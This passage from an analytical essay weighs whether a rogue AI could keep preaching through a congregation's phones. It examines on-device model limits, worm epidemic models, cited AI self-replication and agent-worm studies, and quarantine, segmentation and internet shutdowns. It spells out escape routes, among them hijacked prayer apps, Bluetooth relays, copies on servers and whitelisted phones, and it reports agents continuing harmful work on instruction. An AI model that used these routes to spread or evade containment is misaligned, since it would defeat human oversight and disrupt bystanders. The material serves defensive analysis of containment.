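| A typical phone model | 3 billion | 1.5 GB | Easily |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | No |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | No |

The formula gives a minimum, because the model also needs memory for the conversation so far, and the operating system and other apps need some too. *CORE* (2025) describes a compressed 7-billion-parameter model that used just under 7 GB on a Xiaomi 15 Pro, although its weights would take up only 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Heavier compression reduces the memory needed. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Li, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple trained to work with 2-bit weights, which would take up about 0.75 GB.

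Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself from Canada to India in the Palisade experiment, would leave 2.5 GB of memory for everything else on a 16 GB Pixel, which is probably too little. Phones with much more memory may be slow to arrive because the price of mobile memory rose from about $2.80 to about $12 per gigabyte between 2025 and 2026, according to IBTimes Australia.

### Whether a phone could keep up with a sermon

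Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. People listen at about 3.3 tokens a second on average, according to research cited in *EnerInfer* (2026). At that rate, a 40-minute sermon is about 7,900 tokens, and a phone that generates tokens more slowly can't deliver it live.

To produce each token, a phone normally reads all the model's weights from memory, which limits its speed more than the arithmetic does. A phone that could read 50 GB a second would produce at most 33 tokens a second with 1.5 GB of weights (50 ÷ 1.5). With 13.5 GB, it would produce fewer than four, even if the weights fit in memory.

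A phone running a model slows down as it heats up. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen 2.5 1.5B 20 times on each of two phones, with a one-second pause between runs. An iPhone 16 Pro peaked at about 40 tokens a second and settled at 23.7 once hot. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra settled at about 10. Even the hot Samsung generated text three times as fast as people listen, so it would need to run the model only about a third of the time during a sermon, and the pauses would help it cool.

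The battery would last too. The iPhone used 5 per cent of its charge to generate about 16,400 tokens, and the Samsung used 7 per cent for about 12,900. At those rates, generating the text of a 40-minute sermon would use about 2 per cent of the iPhone's charge and 4 per cent of the Samsung's. The loudspeaker and speech software would use some more, as would a larger model.

Answering questions is harder, because a model has to process the question and its instructions before it can reply. The iPhone needed about half a second to process a 258-token prompt, but the Samsung needed 91 seconds. Tummalapalli and colleagues attribute most of this delay to their software and its settings, which they chose partly to keep the phone cool. An AI running on 300 assorted phones would probably have similar problems on some of them. The researchers also limited the model's memory of the conversation to 2,048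 tokens, or about ten minutes of speech. An AI with that limit would lose the beginning of its sermon long before the end.

Android seems better suited than iOS to running a model unnoticed. The Samsung ran its model as a background service for about 50 minutes with the screen off, so a phone in a coat pocket could do the same. iOS normally suspends an app soon after the user leaves it, and closes apps when memory runs short. An app that plays audio may keep running, but iOS restricts its use of the graphics processor, which these models often rely on. An AI that controlled the operating system could get round these limits, but one confined to an ordinary iPhone app would probably have to keep the app on the screen, where the owner could close it.

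### The models that phones run at the end of 2026

Apple has two current on-device models. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, and Apple's graders preferred its answers on 45.6 per cent of prompts and the 2025 version's on 23.3 per cent. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, which would take up 10 GB at 4 bits each. The phone keeps them all in flash storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion into memory for a given request. This lets the model run on phones with 12 GB of memory, according to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*.

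AFM 3 Core Advanced can also speak. Apple's evaluators rated its voice 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the company's existing speech software. These are Apple's own ratings, but they suggest that a phone could sound reasonably natural without a connection.

Google bases its counterpart, Gemini Nano 4, on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. Both can process speech as well as text, according to Android Developers' *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, so a phone could use either one to follow a spoken question. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, reports that a version of E2B runs on the Pixel 10 without an internet connection and can plan trips and carry out commands on the phone.

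Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) reports independent tests of a preview on a Pixel 10 Pro XL. The smaller model averaged 19 tokens a second, about twice as fast as Gemini Nano 3, although Google had claimed it would be up to four times as fast. The larger model averaged 5.3 and sometimes dropped to 2, which is too slow for live speech. Both miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" but summarised a paragraph well. A sermon depends more on fluent writing than on counting, so such mistakes wouldn't necessarily reveal that the speaker was an AI.

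Few phones in an ordinary congregation would have Gemini Nano 4. In August 2026, Google listed only seven phone models that supported it (Keverenge, 2026, *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*). The developer preview reached the Pixel 11 only in November (石井, 2026, *Pixel 11「Gemini Nano 4（プレビュー）」ついに展開*). Earlier versions of Gemini Nano are more common, but the total of more than 140 million devices (Android Developers Blog, 2026) is still a small share of the Android phones in use.

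Shams (2026), an independent researcher, describes running a much larger open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on an iPhone 17 Pro Max in *Paging the Experts*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (about 3 billion of 35 billion here). The 20 GB file stayed in flash storage, and the program fetched the parts it needed for each token. Its measured memory use peaked below 3 GB. In runs of 512 tokens, it ran at only about 2 tokens a second because fetching weights took so much time.

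At that speed, the phone would need more than an hour to write a 40-minute sermon. It could write the sermon before the service and store it, but it couldn't keep up a conversation. Shams also estimated a battery drain of 1.9 percentage points for 512 tokens, which would come to about 30 per cent for the whole sermon. That figure is based on a single recording from an uncalibrated estimator, but it is far higher than the 2 to 4 per cent for the small model.

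| Model | Size | Measured speed | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Under 1 GB | 23.7 tokens/s when hot | iPhone 16 Pro |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Under 1 GB | About 10 tokens/s when hot | Galaxy S24 Ultra |
| Gemini Nano 4 Fast (Gemma 4 E2B) | 4.2 GB | 19 tokens/s | Pixel 10 Pro XL |
| Gemini Nano 4 Full (Gemma 4 E4B) | 5.9 GB | 5.3 tokens/s | Pixel 10 Pro XL |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 20 GB, in flash | About 2 tokens/s | iPhone 17 Pro Max |

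Talking is also much easier for a small model than acting, so a phone could plausibly preach on its own well before it could break into the phone beside it. In *CORE*, the 7-billion-parameter model took about 140 seconds for its share of an ordinary multi-step phone task, even though a larger cloud model did part of the work. A desktop graphics card cut this to 32 seconds. In Zhou and Freeman's worm study, small models couldn't spread without GLM-5.2 directing them.

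### Getting the weights onto 300 phones

A phone with a 20 Mbit/s connection needs 90 minutes to download 13.5 GB (108,000 megabits ÷ 20 Mbit/s = 5,400 seconds). The 1.5 GB model takes ten minutes. Both times are for a phone that isn't sharing its connection.

The hall's 300 phones would need 6,000 Mbit/s in total to download at 20 Mbit/s each. If they share 200 Mbit/s through the building's Wi-Fi or one mobile cell, downloading the larger model to every phone would take 45 hours, and the smaller one would take five. *Prima.cpp* (2025) reports 320 to 610 Mbit/s between devices on a home Wi-Fi network. Even at 610 Mbit/s, the smaller model would take more than an hour and a half to reach every phone. During the downloads, video calls would stall and web pages would hardly load, and on a mobile cell this would also affect people outside the hall.

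A router could instead broadcast one copy to every phone at once. Wi-Fi usually sends broadcasts far more slowly than ordinary traffic, and *Broadcast Rate Limits in Wi-Fi* (2026) treats this limit as a bottleneck for devices that run a model together. At 6 Mbit/s, the 1.5 GB model would take 33 minutes if no phone missed any data. Of these methods, only broadcasting could finish within a 40-minute service, and it would need special software on every phone.

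An AI would do better to install the model beforehand. Each phone could download it at home during the week, perhaps as part of an update to a prayer app, so nobody in the hall would notice unusual traffic. A download might not even be necessary, because Apple and Google both let apps use the models they have already put on the phone. A hijacked app on a recent phone could use the built-in model to write a sermon. In either case, the model would already be on the phones by the time anyone cut the hall's network on Sunday.

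### One larger model across many phones

Together, the 300 phones have far more memory than any one of them, so an AI might divide a large model among them. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to do this. In tensor parallelism, the devices share the work within each layer of the model and combine their results. In pipeline parallelism, each device holds a few complete layers and passes its output to the next device.

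Tensor parallelism is a poor fit for phones because the devices have to exchange results twice in every block of layers, as *PRISM* (2025) explains. A model with 64 blocks would need 128 exchanges per token. At 5 milliseconds each, these alone would take 0.64 seconds, about twice the time available for each token of live speech. *Model-Distributed Inference for Large Language Models at the Edge* (2025) rejects the method for physically separate devices for this reason.

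A pipeline needs fewer exchanges but still has to wait for the network. A model chooses each token on the basis of all the earlier ones, so the first phone can't begin the next token until the last phone has finished the current one. The time per token is therefore:

time per token = computing time on all the phones + number of links × delay per link

If the 13.5 GB model were split across ten phones, each would hold 1.35 GB. With each phone reading 50 GB a second, the phones would take 0.27 seconds per token to read the weights in turn, the same as one phone that could hold the whole model. Extra phones therefore add memory but don't make a single voice faster. Ten links at 5 milliseconds each would add 0.05 seconds, giving about 3.1 tokens a second, just short of the pace of speech.

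Measured delays are longer. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B on two PCs connected by Wi-Fi. One PC alone produced 24.5 tokens a second, and the pair produced 16.3. Splitting the model added about 20 milliseconds to each token, 6 from the network and 14 from software overhead. At 20 milliseconds per link, the ten phones would produce about 2.1 tokens a second.

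A small model can reduce the waiting by guessing the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one trip through the pipeline. In the PC test this made generation about 1.5 times as fast, and the same gain would bring the ten phones back to roughly 3 tokens a second. Ten recent phones might therefore just manage to run a mid-sized model fast enough for slow preaching, at least on a quiet network.

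The phones would not support GLM-5.2. Stored at 4 bits per weight, the model would need 75 phones with 5 GB of memory free on each, and many phones in a congregation couldn't spare that much. If each link between phones took 20 milliseconds, the links alone would add 1.5 seconds to every token. This supports Gruetzemacher's concession that such an AI might be far too slow.

A pipeline is also fragile. If each of the 75 phones has a 1 per cent chance of dropping out in any minute, the chance that all of them last the minute is about 47 per cent (0.99^75). Software could keep spare copies of each part, but these would use more memory. The 95 per cent of people who turned off their phones would almost certainly break the pipeline, whereas the AI would keep preaching through 15 phones that each ran their own small model.

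These calculations are more uncertain than the single-phone figures. The PC test had only two machines, and the system in *Prima.cpp* ran on four home devices, one of them a phone. A rival program failed on that phone because it needed root access (full control of the operating system). Hundreds of phones sharing one Wi-Fi channel would probably have longer delays than either test network.

### What a network cut does to each arrangement

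Unplugging only the internet cable may leave the router's Wi-Fi running, which would let phones in the hall keep exchanging data through it.

| Arrangement | Plausible at the end of 2026? | Internet cut, Wi-Fi still on | All connections cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote model or copies on servers | Yes | Live voice stops | Live voice stops |
| Small model on each phone | Yes, on recent phones | Continues | Continues |
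| Large sparse model in one phone's flash storage | Yes, but too slow for live speech | Continues | Continues |
| Mid-sized model split across about ten phones | Barely, and untested in a crowd | Continues | Stops |
| GLM-5.2 split across 75 phones | No, not for live speech | Continues, if it ever worked | Stops |

A remote model is most plausible, since it works with old phones and needs no large download. Copies on hijacked servers would have the same advantages, and phones could query them much as weak devices did in the worm built by Guan and colleagues.

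The AI could plausibly use both remote and local models. Suppose a remote model speaks through all 300 phones, and 30 of them also have a small model in reserve. Once the phones lose every connection, 270 go quiet and 30 continue, about half as loud as before. Their answers would probably be worse without the larger model. The hall's Wi-Fi would need to be turned off as well as the internet, because otherwise the 30 phones could send their speech to the others.

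## Whether isolation could outrun the spread

Isolating the machines that hold an AI contains it only if the AI hasn't already spread to others. While people isolate the infected machines they know about, the remaining ones may be infecting more. Whether people can catch up depends on how fast the AI spreads and how fast they isolate machines. Epidemiologists use a simple model to compare these rates, and researchers have applied it to computer viruses since at least 1991.

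### How a worm grows

In its simplest form, the model is:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

N is the number of machines the worm can infect, I is the number infected now, and dI/dt is the number of new infections per hour. The spread rate, b, is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per hour if all the others were clean. The part in brackets is the share of machines still clean, since attempts on infected machines add no new infections.

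Suppose the worm is on one of the 300 phones and b is 1 per hour. At first almost all the other phones are clean, so the number of infected phones doubles about every 42 minutes (ln 2 ÷ b). Growth is fastest when the worm has reached 150 phones, which together infect another 75 per hour. Growth then slows because more and more attempts hit phones that already have the worm.

The model describes an average outbreak, but real ones vary a lot because a worm that happens to infect a few extra machines early gains a lead that keeps growing. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated the same worm 100 times. After four hours it had infected 55 per cent of vulnerable machines on average, but a defender preparing for 95 outbreaks out of 100 had to plan for 80 per cent. An outbreak that starts from a handful of phones would be at least as unpredictable.

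### When an outbreak shrinks

People also clean or isolate machines, which adds a second term:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − gI

Here g is the rate at which people remove infected machines. If a machine stays infected for two hours on average before they remove it, g is 0.5 per hour. The outbreak shrinks when b(1 − I/N) is less than g, meaning that people remove infected machines faster than those machines infect others. Early on, nearly all machines are clean, so b must be less than g. If b is 1 per hour, people have to isolate phones within an hour of infection, on average.

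Even if they miss that target, the outbreak may not reach every phone. With b at 1 and g at 0.5, it levels off at half the phones, because N(1 − g/b) is 150. This assumes that a cleaned phone can catch the worm again. *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) also uses a version in which cleaned machines are immune. In that version the worm eventually runs out of machines to infect, but the condition for stopping it at the start is the same.

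*AgentWorm* (2026) applies this threshold to AI agents that pass malicious instructions to each other. It assumes that people clear 5 per cent of infected agents in each round of interaction. The ratio of spread to removal is then between 21 and 32, and any ratio above 1 is enough for an outbreak. If the congregation's 300 phones had assistants like these, between 286 and 291 would stay infected. By the same formulas, people would have to clear roughly 66 to 81 per cent of infected agents in every round to make the outbreak shrink. The success rates used in these calculations come from tests, but the number of contacts per round is an assumption, so the figures are more useful as a warning about occasional manual checks than as a forecast.

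### Ten minutes for Slammer

Slammer was a worm that attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines were infected within ten minutes, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues reported in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). The same team's longer study, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), puts the total infected at 75,000 or more. Slammer had no malicious payload, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre's terminals.

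The worm's 376 bytes fitted into a single packet, which an infected machine could send to random addresses without waiting for replies. Each infected machine sent about 4,000 packets a second on average. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's roughly 4.3 billion addresses, it hit about 0.07 vulnerable machines per second (4,000 × 75,000 ÷ 2³²). Zou and colleagues use this figure for b. It gives a doubling time of ten seconds, close to the measured 8.5.

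After about three minutes, Slammer's growth fell below the model's curve because its copies were competing with each other for bandwidth. The slowdown did little to help defenders. Many sites began filtering the worm's packets within an hour, a fast response for people, but even the earliest filters came long after it had infected almost every machine it could, so they reduced the traffic without limiting the spread.

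Slammer was also unusually easy to filter, because little critical communication depended on the port it used (a port is a numbered channel for one kind of traffic). According to *Inside the Slammer Worm*, if Slammer had used the port for web pages, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm. An AI that spread through a phone's ordinary app traffic would pose the same problem.

### How fast and how complete a quarantine must be

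*Internet Quarantine* examines what a defence would need to achieve against a slower worm, modelled on Code Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in July 2001. Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered across the internet, with each infected one probing ten random addresses a second. They ran each outbreak for 24 hours, about the shortest time they thought specialists would need to develop and distribute a cure.

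The first model assumed an ideal defence, in which every clean machine in the world learned of an infection after a set delay and started blocking. Blacklisting blocked all traffic from the infected address, while content filtering blocked any message containing the worm's recognisable code, whoever sent it. To keep the worm to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines, blacklisting had to take effect within 20 minutes of each infection, and content filtering within two hours of the start of the outbreak. If blacklisting took two hours, the worm infected every vulnerable machine within a day.

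The limit is 20 minutes because an infected machine in this simulation took about that long on average to hit a vulnerable one (2³² ÷ (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,190 seconds). If the others block it sooner, it infects fewer than one of them on average and the outbreak dies out. Faster worms leave less time. At 100 probes a second, keeping the infection to 10 per cent required blacklisting within 3 minutes or filtering within 18. At 1,000 probes a second, even filtering had to start within 2 minutes.

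Next, they dropped the assumption that everybody takes part. The first three rows below are for the Code Red-like worm with a two-hour reaction time, and the last is for a worm ten times as fast.

| Who filters | Result after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 75 per cent of customer networks | More than 25 per cent infected |
| The 20 largest internet providers | A minority infected |
| The 40 largest internet providers | Less than 5 per cent infected |
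| The 100 largest providers, against the faster worm | At least 18 per cent infected, even with a reaction time under one second |

Quarantine worked better at a few large providers than at thousands of customer networks because the providers also carry other people's traffic. But even though the 100 largest covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks, the fast worm still got through the remaining 0.3 per cent. This is a strong argument against relying on a network quarantine alone. The percentages come from a 2001 map of the internet and would be different today.

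Quarantine might work less well against an AI worm than against Code Red, because content filtering relies on a pattern that stays the same. Moore, Shannon and colleagues point out that filtering may work no better than blacklisting against a worm that keeps changing its form. The worm built by Guan and colleagues wrote a new attack for each machine, but its behaviour was still recognisable. It connected to its other copies on unusual ports, added its own login keys and tried the same passwords on many machines. Its makers hadn't tried to hide any of this, and they warn that a real attacker could.

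### Why the Toronto worm took days

Guan and colleagues' worm needed about five days to reach half of its 33-machine test network. It was slow because it had to reason about every target, with separate model calls at each step of an attack to draft a plan, check the plan against earlier failures, choose an action, summarise the result and assess its progress. One target could take hundreds of calls.

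Its growth was also closer to linear than exponential. The number of infected machines rose by a similar amount each day at first, then more slowly as the worm reached the hardest targets. Guan and colleagues describe this pattern but don't explain the linear start. One likely cause is the shared pool of GPUs that did the reasoning in the main runs. Each run could make only about ten requests at once, however many copies there were. Once the copies reached that limit, each new one slowed the others down. In the model, b fell as I rose, so their product stayed about the same. Slammer's copies slowed each other down in a similar way when they ran out of bandwidth.

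The pool may not be the whole explanation, because a single copy could hardly have used all ten slots. The network was also small enough for five doublings to fill it, so exponential growth would have had little time to show. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports roughly linear growth among AI agents that infected each other through shared files, and attributes it to the shrinking number of uninfected agents. Early in the spread, each infected agent infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and that average later fell below 1.

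In a real outbreak, every captured machine with a GPU would add computing power, whereas the laboratory's pool was fixed. Growth could therefore become exponential if the worm kept finding such machines. But it might start more slowly than in the laboratory, because an attacker with a single GPU couldn't serve ten requests at once as easily as the pool did.

Guan and colleagues expect the spread to speed up as hardware gets faster and models become more efficient, since each model call would take less time. Better models should also waste fewer attempts. Faulty attack code caused about two-thirds of the worm's failed exploits, and models have been getting better at writing code. In the Palisade experiment, the three hops from Canada to India took an average of 54 minutes each, though that was a single successful chain against easy targets. If every copy infected one new machine at that pace,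 the number of infected machines would double about once an hour.

An AI worm could also spend hours finding one flaw that many phones share, then release a small, conventional worm that exploits it at network speed without reasoning about each target. This combination might be the most dangerous for the hall, but defenders would again have a fixed attack to filter and a single flaw to patch. They would have to act quickly, since attackers were exploiting one of the flaws used in the Toronto tests, in the Marimo programming notebook, within ten hours of its disclosure.

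### Segmentation and zero trust

People can also slow a worm before anyone detects it. The spread rate is roughly a product of three things:

b = attempts per hour × share of machines within reach × chance that an attempt succeeds

Segmentation reduces the share of machines that an infection can reach. An administrator groups the machines that need to communicate and places a filter between the groups. The filter drops any traffic not on a list of permitted connections. If a machine in one group becomes infected, the administrator can close off that group while the others carry on. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends microsegmentation, which uses small, isolated groups. It says this limits an attacker's movement from one machine to the next (lateral movement) and makes the groups easier to monitor.

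The Toronto network was flat, meaning every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. If they had divided it into 11 sealed groups of three, the worm could not have spread beyond the group it started in. Real groups are seldom sealed, because people need shared printers, files and login servers, and a worm can cross between groups wherever a permitted connection leads to a machine with a flaw.

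Suppose the hall's network divides the 300 phones into 30 groups of ten. A worm that picks phones at random can then reach only 9 of the other 299, so its spread rate falls by 97 per cent. A worm that first checks which phones respond would infect its nine neighbours as fast as before and then stop, so dividing the network would limit the size of the outbreak more than its early speed. Many Wi-Fi routers can also stop phones from contacting each other at all, while leaving their internet connection on. Neither measure helps against an AI that reaches each phone separately from a server, for example through a hijacked prayer app.

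Zero trust reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds. On many older networks, a machine that has got inside can use most services without further questions. Under zero trust, every request is checked:

1. A phone asks for a particular service, such as the church's file store.
2. A checkpoint verifies who the user is and which phone is asking.
3. It considers the circumstances, for example whether the phone has its security updates and whether the request is normal for that user.
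4. It grants access to that service only.
5. It keeps checking during the connection and can end it at any time.

CISA's *The Journey to Zero Trust* (2025) explains that rules of this kind consider more than a machine's network address and apply to continued access as well as the first request. They would have hampered the Toronto worm, whose copies shared the passwords they found, so that one machine's password could immediately open another. A stolen password is less useful when the checkpoint must also recognise the device. An AI that fully controls a trusted phone might still pass, because its requests come from the right device and the right account.

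An example with invented numbers shows how the measures combine. Suppose an infected phone makes two attempts an hour, can reach all the others and succeeds half the time, so b is 1 per hour. If segmentation leaves a tenth of the phones within reach and access checks cut the success rate to 20 per cent, b falls to 0.04 per hour (2 × 0.1 × 0.2). If people need ten hours to isolate an infected phone, g is 0.1 per hour. Without the measures the outbreak would have grown rapidly, but with them it shrinks because b is less than g, even though isolation takes just as long.

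Guan and colleagues recommend both measures but didn't test their worm against either. A small test by Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, gives some direct evidence about network separation. They started two software containers, which are meant to keep programs apart, and found that one could read data from the other because the software put both on the same network by default. The transfer failed when they turned off the receiving container's network, and also in another system that gives each project its own network. The transfer was an ordinary request made without an AI, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could get around the barrier.

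The same study suggests that the success rate can be high when assistants spread instructions instead of software. Agents carried out prohibited actions in at most 5 per cent of normal tasks. When the researchers gave them a record of unfinished harmful work and told them to continue it, the agents did so in 40 to 95 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues didn't observe an outbreak, but an assistant might well pass on an unwanted sermon even if it would never start one.

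Automatic quarantine can slow the spread further. Zou and colleagues propose isolating a machine as soon as it looks suspicious and releasing it after a short time, even if nobody has inspected it. In their simulation of a Slammer-like worm, an infected machine was flagged after five seconds on average and then isolated for ten seconds. About two-thirds of infected machines were in isolation at any moment, which cut the worm's spread rate to a third. False alarms disconnected each healthy machine for ten seconds about twice a day.

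That is a good trade-off, but people still couldn't have cleaned machines by hand fast enough to stop Slammer. By the study's formulas, they would have had about 37 seconds to clean each infected machine with the quarantine, up from about 14 seconds without it. Against a worm that takes hours for each target, the same threefold slowdown could give staff most of an extra day.

### Three missed phones

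Suppose the congregation isolates and cleans 297 of its 300 phones, then turns them back on without repairing the flaw that let the AI in. The three phones they missed still carry it. If the number of infected phones doubles unchecked, the AI is back on all 300 after about 6.6 doublings (log₂(300 ÷ 3)). The spread is slower in the full model, because attempts increasingly hit phones that already have the AI. After 6.6 of the initial doubling times it has about half the phones, and it needs about 13 to reach 297.

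| Doubling time | Time for 6.6 doublings | What people could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (Slammer) | 56 seconds | Almost nothing, so only automatic measures would help |
| One minute | Under 7 minutes | Turn the phones off again, if they notice at once |
| One hour | About 6 hours 40 minutes | Trace and isolate the three phones, if somebody is on duty |
| One day | About 6 days 15 hours | Find the phones and repair the flaw on most of the others |

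Phones can infect each other silently, so the delays in the 2026 incidents are a better guide to response time than how quickly the congregation would notice a voice. OpenAI's fastest stop took about two and three-quarter hours. In that time, three infected phones would become about 20 if the number doubled every hour, and the whole group would be infected if it doubled every minute. The eight and a half days between the first theft of Hugging Face's data and OpenAI's first stop would be too long to contain the spread even if the number doubled only once a day.

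The number of compromised phones is unlikely to double every minute if each phone must download a model, because the hall's shared connection would need about five hours to deliver even a small model to every phone. A small program that relies on a model running elsewhere could spread much faster.

A more thorough first sweep delays the AI's return by only a few doublings. If people miss 30 phones, the AI is back on all 300 after 3.3 doublings, and each tenfold reduction in the number missed adds only another 3.3. Reducing the spread rate b to a tenth makes every doubling take ten times as long. Once most phones are isolated, slowing the spread from the rest is therefore usually better than continuing to search at the same pace, unless the search is likely to find all of them.

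Repairing the flaw is better still, because a repaired phone no longer counts towards N. The 297 owners could keep their phones off until a repair is ready. This would keep the AI from returning to those phones, however fast it spreads, but the owners could be without them for days.

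## Whether a network can be cut off, and what the cut costs

Cutting a network slows an AI's spread and can stop it from speaking live to the congregation, but only if the cut closes every route the AI could use, and a phone may have four or five. Cuts made farther from the hall close more of these routes but also disconnect more bystanders.

### The hall and the nearest masts

Whoever runs the hall can unplug the router in seconds, but phones may then switch to mobile data or to a neighbour's Wi-Fi that they have used before. A computer in the church office may also have a separate internet connection.

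Nobody in the hall controls the mobile network. An operator can turn off a cell, the area served by one set of antennas, from its control centre. A phone that loses its cell searches for another, so every operator has to turn off all of its cells that reach the hall. In a village with one mast, one or two phone calls may be enough to arrange this. In a city centre, a dozen cells might reach the hall and also serve thousands of people outside it.

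Phones cut off from the network can still reach each other by Bluetooth. It works over ten metres or so and can carry about a megabit per second, enough for more than a dozen streams of speech at 64 kilobits per second. If malicious software controlled the phones, one phone with a connection could pass the sermon to its neighbours, and they could relay it across the hall. A satellite dish on the roof would be enough to keep that phone online. Some recent phones can also reach satellites directly, but the connection is slow and works badly indoors.

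Shutting down the cell masts would be a poor way to silence the phones in this congregation, because ushers would still have to ask everyone to turn off Bluetooth, and they could just as easily ask people to turn off their phones.

### One carrier

A mobile carrier can disconnect all its customers at once, because their data passes through a small number of central systems on the way to the internet. An accidental failure gives some idea of how much traffic would remain if one provider went offline. *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), by Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, describes a power failure in the US Virgin Islands that took the main provider's traffic almost to zero. Total traffic fell by only about 60 per cent on St. Thomas and about 40 per cent on St. Croix, because other providers were still working.

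Phones can also change networks. A visitor's phone with a foreign SIM card can often roam onto a rival carrier. A local customer's phone can normally use a rival only for emergency calls, but it can still use Wi-Fi or share a nearby phone's connection. If 120 of the 300 phones use the carrier that shuts down, the remaining 180 keep their connections and could relay the sermon to the other 120.

### A whole country

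A government that wants to cut off a country usually orders the internet providers to do it. One way they can do this is to withdraw their routes. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and once a provider stops announcing its addresses, other networks have no route to its customers. Egypt's main providers did this on the night of 27 January 2011, during mass protests, and kept most of the country offline for about five days. One provider, Noor, which served the stock exchange, stayed online several days longer than the rest.

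The other way is filtering, in which providers keep announcing their routes but their equipment discards all traffic except what is on an approved list. This takes more preparation but lets a government keep its own services running.

Iran apparently used filtering for both of its national shutdowns in 2026. Cloudflare (2026) found that the country's older-style addresses (IPv4), which carried the remaining traffic, stayed in the global routing tables throughout. The newer ones (IPv6) disappeared from the tables several hours before the January cut. Lantern (2026) instead describes a nationwide withdrawal of routes. Cloudflare's account is more convincing because it rests on routing data and explains why a little traffic continued.

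In the cut of 8 January, traffic fell by nearly 90 per cent in the 30 minutes after 16:30 UTC and was effectively zero by 18:45, according to Cloudflare posts quoted by PC Watch (2026). That would be quick enough to interrupt a worm whose infections double every hour, if officials gave the order early, but not one like Slammer, which infected most of its targets in ten minutes.

The table lists these shutdowns with other recent ones that Cloudflare measured. The figures for Sudan and Iraq come from Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*.

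| Shutdown | Measured loss of traffic | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, 29 October 2025 | More than 90% | About 26 hours before traffic began to return |
| Iran, 8 January 2026 | Effectively all | 19 days, with two brief returns |
| Uganda, 13 January 2026 | Effectively all | Four days until partial return, 13 until full return |
| Iran, 28 February 2026 | Well over 99% | 87 days until partial return |
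| Republic of Congo, 15 March 2026 | Nearly all | About 60 hours |
| Sudan, April 2026 | Not given | Ten cuts of about 3.5 hours during exams |
| Iraq, June 2026 | Not given | Three cuts of about 90 minutes during exams |

Governments in Sudan and Iraq have cut access to stop students from cheating. Their shutdowns are better models for a response to an AI than Iran's, because the two governments set the period in advance and restored service when it ended. A 90-minute cut would outlast a 40-minute sermon, but it would also disconnect millions of people outside the hall.

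National cuts have become common. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026) describes how authorities have come to treat a once rare measure as routine. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), written for the campaign group Access Now, counts at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Conflict was the most common trigger, accounting for 125 of them. This broad count includes blocks on single platforms. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* (2026) gives a much smaller figure of 69 total or partial shutdowns in eight countries between October 2025 and the end of October 2026.

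Shutdowns also tend to last longer than the events that prompted them. Rosson and Anthonio found that 75 of the shutdowns in 2025 continued into 2026, and they report in *Deliberately forgotten* (2026) that shutdowns with no end date increase every year. Ohlsen reports that when Iran's second cut ended, traffic returned to 40 per cent of its earlier level, climbed as high as 90 per cent and then settled at about 59 per cent. A government that cut off a country to contain an AI would have an even better excuse to delay restoring access, because it could never be quite sure that no copies of the AI remained.

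The Internet Society sees no evidence that internet shutdowns achieve their goals, but those goals include keeping the peace and preventing exam fraud, which have little in common with stopping software. The nearest precedent is a 2025 shutdown in Iran. According to Briefly's *Iran's internet goes dark amid mass protests*, it was meant to prevent cyberattacks, though the government may have had other purposes it didn't state.

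### What still gets through

An AI needs very little traffic, so even a 99 per cent cut can leave enough for it to use. At Uganda's domestic exchange, where local providers hand traffic to each other, traffic fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1. The remaining gigabit per second could carry more than 15,000 live voices at 64 kilobits per second each (1,000,000 ÷ 64), or deliver the 13.5 GB weights of a mid-sized model in under two minutes. Sending commands to programs already in place takes far less.

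An AI can use the capacity only if it has access to it. In Iran, the authorities let selected users reach approved sites through "whitelists" and what Iranians call white SIM cards. An AI that had hijacked an approved user's phone, or had a copy on an approved server, could probably have connected the same way. The 300 phones would most likely not be on the list, so a voice sent to them from abroad would no longer be heard in the hall.

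Cutting a country's connections at the border might not stop a voice from inside the country, because domestic connections would still work. To stop that traffic, a government has to disrupt connections inside the country too, as Iran did in January. Internet Society notes that many local websites also became unreachable, and Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) reports that only 3 per cent of domestic devices responded to measurement at the height of the blackout. Lantern adds that people reportedly couldn't make domestic phone calls. A cut this deep would hamper copies of the AI on servers throughout the country, but not copies on phones.

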